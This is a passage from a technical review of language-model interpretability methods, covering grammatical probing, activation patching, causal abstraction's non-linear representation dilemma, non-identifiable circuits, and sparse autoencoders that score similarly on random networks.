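The result for reflexives may not reflect grammar either. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict the similarity between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech, which doesn't depend on sentence structure. The probe's score correlated strongly with accuracy on irregular verb forms, such as *Aaron broke the unicycle* versus *Aaron broken the unicycle*. An isolated correlation between a probe and a grammar test can therefore appear even when the probe doesn't measure grammar.

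Thirty-two models are enough to rule out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The slope for the structural probe on the whole benchmark corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. A comparison across models also can't settle whether any one model uses the structure its probe finds. Two models might rely on trees equally heavily, but one might store them in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read.

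Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked within each model as well. In more than 85% of the BLiMP sets, the probe's trees were about as accurate for pairs the model failed as for pairs it passed. For four difficult sets, they checked whether the tree contained the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. If a model passed 90% of the pairs and the probe found the link in half of them, the two could match at most 60% of the time. The similar tree accuracy for passed and failed pairs is better evidence that the probe's trees don't explain the model's mistakes.

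### Encoded but not decoded

A model can fail a grammatical test because it never worked out the structure, or because it did but the result didn't affect its output. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tried to tell these two causes apart with pairs such as *John told Mary to leave* and *John promised Mary to leave*. Mary is to leave in the first sentence, and John in the second. A model that always chose the noun nearest to *leave* would get the first right and the second wrong.

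They wrote 48 such sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, and measured the same choice between two nouns in three ways. The first was behaviour, meaning which noun the model preferred when asked who was to leave or which paraphrase was better. The second applied the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, to see which noun the model would favour if it stopped there. The third was the accuracy of a linear probe. In the table, "instruct" marks models with further training to follow instructions.

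| Model | Behaviour | Best output-layer reading | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 59.4 | 70.8 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 51.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 79.2 | 79.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 57.3 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 51.0 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B instruct | 46.9 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

In every model, the probe is at least as accurate as the output-layer reading, which is at least as accurate as the model's behaviour. The gap between probe and behaviour was largest when Qwen3-0.6B instruct answered questions about sentences like the one with *promised*. The model was right 25% of the time, while the probe was right 90% of the time.

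Part of this ordering comes from how the scores are calculated. The behaviour score averages two question formats, the output-layer score is the best from any layer, and the probe score is the best from any layer and any of five combinations of activations. With random guessing on 48 items, the best of ten independent attempts would average about 61%. The probe scores for Gemma and Llama instruct are not far above that. But choosing the best result can't explain scores above 90%.

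A probe could also reach those high scores by detecting whether the sentence contains *told* or *promised* and learning from its labels which noun goes with which verb. In German, all eight sentences of the *promised* kind used the same verb, *versprach*. To check for this shortcut, Lu and colleagues retrained the probe without any of the sentences containing a particular verb, then tested it on those sentences. On sentences like the one with *promised*, accuracy at the best layer fell by at least 30 points in all six smaller models. In Qwen3-14B, it fell only from 95.8% to 94.4% with the probe's default combination of activations.

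So the most striking gap comes from a model in which the probe seems to detect the verb and supply the grammar itself. "Encoded but not decoded" is accurate only if the model encoded who was to leave, and the evidence doesn't show that for the smaller models.

For Qwen3-14B, there is much better evidence that the model encodes the information, and weaker evidence that it fails to use it. Its accuracy on sentences like the one with *promised* was 58% when it chose a paraphrase and 79% when it answered a question. When Lu and colleagues offered the two options in both orders and averaged the results, it was right 94% to 96% of the time. The larger model apparently uses the information, and its failures depend on how the question is asked.

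Lu and colleagues also tried adding the probe's direction to the activations of Qwen3-0.6B instruct, at strengths up to five times their basic unit, to push the model towards the right noun. This corrected none of its 18 wrong answers to questions about sentences like the one with *promised*. They then tried activation patching, which copies activations from one sentence into the model's processing of another. They copied from similar sentences and measured how much more often this fixed a wrong answer when the model had answered the question about the source sentence correctly than when it had not.

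In the two base models tested, patching helped most at or near the layer where the probe did best, by 21 to 24 percentage points. In the two instruct models, it helped most about ten layers after the probe's best layer. In Qwen3-0.6B instruct, for example, the probe did best at layer 16, while patching helped most at layer 26, by 37 points. The paper concludes that instruction training moves the usable form of the information to later layers, so in the layers between, a probe can read the information but it can't yet affect the output.

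That is possible, but the evidence covers only four models, and in three of them the probe probably detects the verb. If so, a ten-layer gap between the best layer for probing and the best layer for patching may show that the two methods pick up different things. In Qwen3-14B, patching was also about equally effective over several layers, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

### Swapping the output of single components

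The best positive evidence that a network uses grammatical structure comes from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026), which patched much smaller parts of the network. The study examined sentences in which a word at the front of a clause fills a gap later on. In *The man knows who the teacher liked*, the object of *liked* is *who*, so the sentence can end there. In *The man knows that the teacher liked*, the verb still needs an object, such as *her*.

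Linguists see the same dependency in constructions that look different, including relative clauses, questions and sentences such as *Actually, the kid the guest hated*. Kumon and Yanaka tested whether a network uses the same components to handle seven of these constructions, looking mainly at Pythia 1B. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which copy information between words, and a block that processes each word separately.

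They ran the model on one sentence of a pair, saved the output of a single component, and inserted it while the model processed the other sentence. Suppose they insert a component's output from the *who* sentence into the *that* sentence. If $p$ is the probability of the next word before the swap and $p'$ the probability after it, the effect is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\textit{her})}{p(\text{full stop})}\times\frac{p'(\text{full stop})}{p'(\textit{her})}\right).$$

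If *her* was ten times as likely as a full stop before the swap and half as likely as a full stop afterwards, the score is $\log 20$, or about 3. A component that carries no relevant information scores zero.

Three attention heads in the middle layers, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from zero), stood out in all seven constructions. They pass information about the filler from the front of the sentence to the verb. Blocks in the early layers process the filler first, and blocks in the later layers turn the result into a prediction. Sentences about capital cities gave a different pattern, even though their related words were a similar distance apart, so these heads don't just carry any information over that distance. Kumon and Yanaka found the same pattern as in the seven constructions in a small set of naturally occurring sentences, and a shared mechanism in two larger Pythia models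 and two Gemma 3 models.

They then checked whether the heads mattered for sentences other than those used to find them. They multiplied the output of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. With factors above 1, accuracy on the filler-gap sets rose, or stayed the same where it was already close to the maximum. Accuracy also improved on kinds of gap that were not used to find the heads, such as missing subjects and missing objects of prepositions.

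Amplifying the heads also noticeably raised accuracy outside filler-gap sentences, including on quantifiers, restrictions on where gaps can occur, and which noun a pronoun or reflexive can refer to. Verb agreement improved too, but only where another noun or a relative clause could lead the model to match the verb to the wrong noun. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may capture hierarchical links between words more generally. Gains this broad also make it harder to rule out that amplifying the heads simply helps the model overall, although the verb agreement pattern counts against that.

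The method can also give a negative result. The same analysis was also applied to words such as *any* and *ever*, which usually need a context such as a negation, a question or a condition. It found no common mechanism, as the eight constructions tested relied on different components. An earlier study used probes to argue that a two-layer LSTM handles all such contexts in the same way, but the results may differ because the studies used different networks.

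Unlike a probe, patching requires no training, so it cannot learn grammar from labels. Kumon and Yanaka compared it with a method that learns an alignment map, and found that the learned method did much worse on new vocabulary and sentence patterns, while the patching results hardly changed. Patching still depends on the researchers' theory, because they choose the sentence pairs. They decided which constructions to count as filler-gap dependencies and which words to contrast, and a different grouping might have revealed a different shared mechanism.

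### What it takes to represent a property

Harding draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for saying that a network represents a property, and a way to test each one.

- Information: the activations carry information about the property. A successful probe is enough to show this.
- Use: the network relies on that information for its task. The test is to reduce the information, leave everything else in the activation unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse.
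- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. The test is to find an error, correct the property in the activation, and see whether the output improves.

The last criterion matters because researchers often use representations to explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT classifies *John danced waltzes across the room* as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes this to BERT representing *waltzes* as a verb. If that is right, changing the activation so that it marks *waltzes* as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. A network that carried no information about *waltzes* would also make mistakes, but they would need a different explanation.

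Probes can still help test whether a network uses a property, because nobody knows how the network's later layers read it. Harding proposes treating probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention should then reduce the information available to every probe that the later layers could plausibly resemble. This gives a new reason to use Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. If the later layers can't be memorising arbitrary labels, a probe that can memorise them is a poor stand-in.

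The filler-gap result meets the first criterion fairly clearly, even without a probe. Swapping the output of one of the three heads changes which word the model predicts next, so the output must carry information about the filler.

It also largely meets the second, since the output changes when the information does. But something else may have changed at the same time. Harding points out that patching isolates a property only if the two sentences differ in nothing else, and *who* and *that* differ in more than whether they fill a gap. Using seven constructions with varied fillers makes it less likely that another difference explains the effect. A further check would be to train probes for other properties, such as tense and number, and see whether their predictions stay the same after the swap.

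The third criterion remains open. Amplifying the heads raised accuracy, so some of the model's errors may come from too weak a signal. But amplifying a head that wrongly indicated there was no filler would strengthen the wrong signal, not correct it. A proper test would take sentences that the model gets wrong, replace only the outputs of these heads with outputs that indicate the right structure, and see whether the errors disappear.

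### How often researchers test for use

Experiments of this kind are still a small part of the field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of grammar in language models built on the transformer, the architecture behind BERT, GPT-2 and nearly all current models. It covers work available by the end of July 2025. Only 19% of the studies used interventions, and the rest were observational.

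In their review, Graichen and colleagues conclude that transformers encode a nontrivial amount of syntactic knowledge, and much of the evidence doesn't depend on probes. On the BLiMP benchmark, the models in the review averaged 72%, where guessing gives 50%, and the best model matched or beat human accuracy in seven of 11 categories. Models that did well on one phenomenon also tended to do well on others. Performance was weaker where grammar interacts with meaning, as with quantifiers and reflexives. The evidence is narrow, though, because 69% of the studies looked only at English and 30% of the results come from BERT alone.

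Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues warn that this figure may partly reflect a tendency to publish positive results. The review classifies each study on 32 variables, including the model, the language and the type of sentences, but the variables it lists don't include whether a probing study used a control task, a random network or any other baseline. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how many of the reported successes would survive such a comparison.

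The review contains one indirect test of what probing success means. The models' behaviour differed clearly between grammatical phenomena, but the probes' success rate hardly varied. If probes measured how well models handle each phenomenon, the two should have varied together. Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch as further evidence that successful probing isn't a reliable sign that a model uses what the probe finds.

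## Proofs that a flexible method can match any algorithm to any network

Swapping activations shows which parts of a network affect its output, but not what steps those parts carry out. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network goes through the same steps as a proposed algorithm. Researchers usually have to learn a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and a flexible enough translation can supply the algorithm by itself. The framework's use of interventions had seemed to avoid the main weakness of probes, which can find information that the network doesn't use.

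### Swapping one step of an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the framework with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task computes two inner variables, $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $B_2$ for whether the second does, and answers yes if they are equal.

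Suppose that each object is coded as 0 or 1, and that a small network, simplified from one of theirs, computes the activation

$$h = \big([x_1-x_2]_+,\ [x_2-x_1]_+,\ [x_3-x_4]_+,\ [x_4-x_3]_+\big),$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers yes if $h_1+h_2=h_3+h_4$. A natural hypothesis is that the first two entries hold $B_1$ and the last two hold $B_2$. To test the part about $B_1$, a researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then copies the first two entries from the source into the base.

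| Run | First pair | Second pair | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | no |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | no |
| Base with $B_1$ from the source | | | (0, 1, 1, 0) | yes |

The algorithm predicts the same change, because with $B_1$ from the source and $B_2$ from the base, neither pair matches and the answer should be yes. If the researcher had wrongly assigned $B_1$ to the first entry alone, the swap would have changed nothing and the network would still have answered no. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

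Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own entries of the activation. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They apply $\phi$ to the base and source activations, replace the base's coordinates for the variable with the source's, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network continue from there. They usually find $\phi$ with distributed alignment search (Geiger et al., 2024), which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains $\phi$ so that the network gives the algorithm's answers after as many swaps as possible. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, Geiger et al. found no good match using separate entries, but they found one after rotating the activations.

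Training the map can bring the researcher's theory into the results, because a probe learns from a treebank's labels and an alignment map learns from the answers of the algorithm the researcher is looking for.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, a perfect match always exists between a network and any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof needs five assumptions:

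- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Pimentel and colleagues relied on the same condition, and Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet it.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads the network to give it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order the algorithm computes them, with at least one entry to spare in each layer.
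- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. The theorem implies that a perfect score with an unrestricted map is no evidence about the steps the network takes between input and output.

The proof relies on what amounts to a lookup table. Suppose there are 16 possible inputs, each with a different activation of four entries. Let $\phi$ turn the activation for input 3 into (3, 3, 3, 3), the one for input 7 into (7, 7, 7, 7), and so on. Every coordinate now identifies the input, so whichever coordinate the researcher assigns to a variable is enough to determine its value. Copying the first coordinate from input 3 into input 7 gives (3, 7, 7, 7). No input produces that combination, so $\phi^{-1}$ can map it to any unused activation. Whoever builds the map works out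 the algorithm's answer after this swap and picks an activation that makes the network give the same answer.

The same trick works for every other combination. Activations consist of real numbers, so infinitely many of them produce each answer, and enough always remain unused to keep the map invertible. All the information about the algorithm is in $\phi$, and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into answers.

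### Experiments on networks that can't do the task

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map on real networks. One used the activation's own entries, one was linear (in effect a rotation), and one was a nonlinear network built from invertible layers.

The first task was to compare two pairs. With a linear map, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer of the trained network, which would normally suggest that the algorithm's variables are harder to access there. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. In the best of five runs, the most complex maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. Simpler maps did increasingly well as training went on.

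The other task was indirect object identification. A model given *Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to* should continue with *Juana*. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The answer is A if the order is ABBA, as it is here, and B if it is ABAB. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 million or more had learned the task.

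With nonlinear maps, accuracy was 100% for models of every size before training. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because untrained models can't do the task. After training, the two smallest models still couldn't do the task, and the maps' accuracy on them was lower than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had confined these models' activations to a few directions, which made the input harder to recover. If so, the score depended more on how well the activations preserved the input than on what the models computed from it.

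In the largest model, an eight-layer map had almost perfect accuracy throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. A linear map came close only at the end, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own, which began to improve around training step 3,000.

A random-network baseline would have exposed the problem here, as it did for probes. When an untrained copy of the model also scores 100%, the trained model's 100% doesn't prove that it uses the algorithm.

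### The dilemma, and a problem with linear maps

Restricting researchers to linear maps blocks the proof. What a linear map does to ordinary activations largely determines what it does to combinations of them, so researchers can't choose a convenient result for each swap. But the restriction depends on the assumption that networks store variables in a form that a linear map can separate, and how networks store variables is part of what researchers want to find out. If the assumption is wrong, a linear map can miss an algorithm that the network uses, but without the restriction, the test can't fail. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

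There is some evidence both for and against linear storage. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the direction of a vector recorded the symbol while its size recorded the position. No rotation puts those positions into separate coordinates. But Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has found a causal variable stored nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the Pythia results as support for linear storage, because the linear map improved as the model did. They admit that they can't justify this formally, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

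The same dilemma arose earlier in the argument over probe capacity. Control tasks and description length were attempts to settle it, but neither produced an agreed way to decide how powerful a probe should be.

Linear maps have a further problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add one entry to its activations that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. No later layer uses this entry, so the model behaves exactly as before. Now suppose someone proposes an absurd rule under which masculine subjects take *is* and feminine ones take *are*.

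Let the unused entry be −2 for *man* and 2 for *woman*, and let the entry that controls the verb be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. *The man next to the counter* has the values (−2, −1), and *The woman next to the counter* has (2, −1). The alignment map uses the diagonal direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the two entries. Copying the component along $u$ from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man gives

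$$\begin{pmatrix}-2\\-1\end{pmatrix}+u\,u^\top\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second entry is now 1, so the model writes *are*, as the absurd rule predicts. The map has linked a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with one that only steers the output, and the paper calls the result a parasite feature. In this toy case, a careful choice of pairs would reveal the mistake. A swap between two sentences about women changes nothing, so the model still writes *is* where the rule predicts *are*.

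The paper also reports parasite features in real models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The conditions for parasite features are probably common, since the useless properties that Ravichander and colleagues found in networks are natural candidates for the unused direction.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

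The philosophers Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that if implementing a computation only means that a system's states can be matched to the computation's states, then implementation is trivial. Chalmers and others replied that the causal relations between the parts must match too. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is stronger than Putnam's and Searle's arguments because it holds even when the causal relations must match.

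They nevertheless accept the theorem's conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some map between the two makes them respond alike to interventions, and they allow any map at all. The theorem is then good news in one respect, because it guarantees that someone with the right map could control the network by setting the algorithm's variables, one at a time, and could predict the result.

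Geiger and colleagues hold that a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining anything. For example, a circuit for the task with two pairs might compute only two values: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer, which it works out directly from all four objects. It never checks the second pair separately. But the second pair matches exactly when those two values agree, so a simple translation turns this circuit into the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$. Many people would object that the circuit doesn't really use that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues attribute this objection to a sense that the algorithm would explain the circuit poorly, but they still count the circuit as an implementation.

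On their account, a good explanation predicts what a system will do in untested situations. Suppose a child succeeds with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If she really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. An alignment map that depends on the details of the original inputs supports no such prediction. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find variables in language models and could then predict how the models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

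This reply concedes a lot. Many papers that use causal abstraction present a high score as evidence that they have discovered how a model works, but on this account the score alone shows only that some translation exists. Geiger and colleagues also make the theorem sound less practical than it is when they describe the required maps as strikingly hard to learn. That was true of only one algorithm in the experiments, the one that copied the first object into its inner variable, which stayed at around 50%. Nonlinear maps for the other algorithms were fairly easy to learn.

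### Why the learned maps work on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting and would be useless for inputs its builder hadn't considered. Yet Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on test inputs that the maps had not seen in training, and the random Pythia models still scored 100%. The theorem can't explain this result, and they leave the explanation to future work.

In a further experiment, accuracy was low when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in the training sentences. A plausible explanation is that the map had learned the task, but only for familiar names. Random layers preserve much of the input, so a powerful map could work out the answer from an untrained model's activations. It would also have to learn which activations make the model produce each name, and it could learn that only for names in the training sentences.

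If the new sentences resemble the training data, success on them is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the algorithm. New vocabulary is a harder test, and Kumon and Yanaka's learned alignment maps did badly on it too. But a map trained on enough names might learn to handle any name, and it would then pass this test even on a network that had learned nothing.

### Two pathways and three explanations

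Flexible maps are only one reason that a network can match several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example so small that no map is needed. A network has an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

$$A = X,\qquad B = X,\qquad Y = A \lor B.$$

The circuit responsible for this behaviour is the set of components that produces it. The standard test is to set every component outside a proposed circuit to zero and check whether the output stays the same.

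| Model | Output on ordinary inputs | Output with $A$ set to 1 | Output with $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full network | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit with $A$ only | $X$ | 1 | $X$ |
| Circuit with $B$ only | $X$ | $X$ | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ and $B$ | $X$ | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits reproduce the network perfectly. Preferring small circuits rules out the one with both components but gives no reason to pick $A$ over $B$, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. If a researcher stopped here and reported that $A$ computes the output, that conclusion would be arbitrary even though the circuit matched the network perfectly.

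Intervening on single components shows which circuit matches the network. With $A$ set to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit with $B$ alone still outputs $X$, which is wrong when the input is 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with $A$ alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components.

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence a method allows singles it out, and non-identifiable if incompatible explanations fit that evidence equally well. A million more ordinary inputs would not rule out any of the three circuits. Only a different kind of test can do that. Setting $A$ to 1 is an interchange intervention, since it gives $A$ the value it has when the input is 1, so interchange-intervention accuracy does better than the standard circuit test in this example. The example is easy because both pathways are known in advance. In a large network, backup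 pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would expose them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a network trained to compute exclusive or, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates on average. They also proposed two algorithms and searched for groups of units that matched the algorithms' inner variables. Both algorithms reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, with 159 perfect matches in total across the two.

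These matches used the network's own units, without a learned change of coordinates, so banning flexible maps would not have removed them. As hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues concede that larger models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. In one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

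### Realists and pragmatists

How much these proofs matter depends on what an explanation is for. A realist thinks a network runs one particular algorithm, which interpretability aims to discover. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, borrows a related pair of terms from the philosophy of science. Structural realists think structures exist independently and science discovers them, while structural idealists think people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it.

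A realist would conclude from 159 perfect matches that the test is too weak and should be stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also suggest testing each explanation against several independent criteria. Simplicity is of limited help because it gave no basis for choosing between $A$ and $B$, and it is hard to see why one extra unit should make an otherwise good explanation false.

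Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it, such as predicting a model's behaviour or changing it, and they accept that more than one explanation may succeed. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Makelov and colleagues objected that learned interventions can activate normally dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues took a similar view to the pragmatists in their 2024 reply, arguing in part that the resulting explanations still allow people to predict and control the model.

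*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists but argues that an explanation must be more than useful. Researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure errors. Once they have fixed these, it is a matter of fact which explanations fit best. If several fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. In the example with two pathways, a researcher who used only ordinary inputs should say that either component is sufficient. The paper argues that realists need this discipline too, because nobody can claim to have found the one true algorithm while the evidence fits several.

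Realists and pragmatists both have grounds to reject the perfect scores on random Pythia models. A realist can say that the models never contained the algorithm, and a pragmatist can say that the algorithm doesn't help predict what the models do, because they don't produce the right name without the map.

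## Feature dictionaries trained on random networks

A sparse autoencoder needs only a network's activations, whereas a probe also needs labels and an alignment map also needs an algorithm to look for. The autoencoder breaks the activations down into thousands of recurring patterns, which people or language models then try to name. It assumes that activations are sums of a few directions, and the usual way of scoring it assumes that a language model can put each direction into words, so it is less free of the analyst's theory than it looks. On several standard scores, autoencoders fitted to networks with random weights have come close to those fitted to trained networks.

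### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

Single entries of an activation are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one entry in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network gives each property its own direction and can therefore store more properties than its activations have entries. The directions overlap, but this causes little interference if only a few properties are present at once.

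A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by rebuilding each activation $x$ as

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in a learned dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is its strength, which is never negative, and $b$ is a constant vector. A direction together with its strength is called a feature. The part of the autoencoder that computes the strengths, the encoder, takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries for each feature, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise the average of

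$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, which pushes most strengths to zero. A version called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

Without such a limit there would be no unique answer, because the dictionary has more directions than the activation has entries. Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. If the network had stored two separate properties with strengths 3 and 4, the autoencoder would wrongly report one feature instead of two, even though it reconstructed the activation perfectly.

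Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 512-dimensional activations of a one-layer language model. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely and found features for DNA sequences and Hebrew text, among others. They chose a simple encoder partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network can't access, which is a long-standing concern about probe capacity. They left open whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

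### Scoring features with a language model

The largest dictionary had 131,072 features, too many to read one by one. EleutherAI, a research group, estimates that automatically explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short explanation. A second run of the model uses only that explanation to predict where else the feature is active. In a test called detection, it picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In a second test, called fuzzing, it receives passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. Researchers can report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

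Paulo and Belrose (2026) object in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores make it difficult to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature. The scores also favour features that are easy to describe. A feature that is active only on the word *small* is among the easiest, and an untrained network can produce one.

### Similar scores from random networks

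Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) applied the random-network baseline to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions.

| Version | Weights in the layers | Word vectors | Same vector each time a word occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Yes |
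| Randomised, word vectors kept | Random | Trained | Yes |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random | Yes |
| Before training | Initial random values | Initial random values | Yes |
| Noise input | Trained | Fresh noise for every token | No |

In the two randomised versions, the new weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active features at a time, then had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 explain and score 100 features from each autoencoder.

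In the largest Pythia, the fuzzing results for the trained network overlapped with those for the three random ones, while the noise version stayed near chance. Random weights were therefore enough for a good score as long as each word kept the same vector, and trained weights were not enough without that consistency. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The trained network had a clearer lead in the smallest models.

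The explanation score also barely depended on the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues shrank the dictionary from 64 times the length of the activation vector to twice its length and allowed only four features to be active at once. The reconstructions became clearly worse, but the explanation scores hardly changed.

Some explanations contain ideas that the network can't have learned. In a fully randomised Pythia-6.9b, one feature's strongest examples were all on the token *Stark*, in *Starkville*, *Stark Raving Solutions* and *Tony Stark*. The feature's explanation was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". A network with random weights has no concept of authority, so the language model that wrote the explanation must have supplied that idea.

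### A difference that the scores miss

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features, and they found evidence of this by measuring how a feature's strength is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total strength that falls on token $t$, the entropy of the distribution is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that is active only on *small* has an entropy of zero, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained networks, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it was usually lower, and the features didn't become more complex with depth. Most were tied to one or a few tokens.

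Only the trained network had features with both high entropy and a high explanation score, meaning that they were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, since the noise version had it at every layer. In the random networks, explanations tended to get worse as the tokens became more varied. Averaging the scores hides this difference between the trained and random networks, because a feature for a single word counts as much as one for an abstract topic.

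Random layers can produce single-word features because they keep words apart, as the earlier tests with probes found. A similar argument covers sparse sums in general. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_i f_i d_i = \sum_i f_i\,(Wd_i),$$

which is a sum of equally few directions with the same strengths. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found signs that these can make activations look sparser than the input. Autoencoders achieved a better balance of accuracy and sparsity on random noise after it had passed through an untrained two-layer network. Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect matters more in Pythia. Either way, a sparse structure can be present in the activations without having come from training.

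### Replies from defenders

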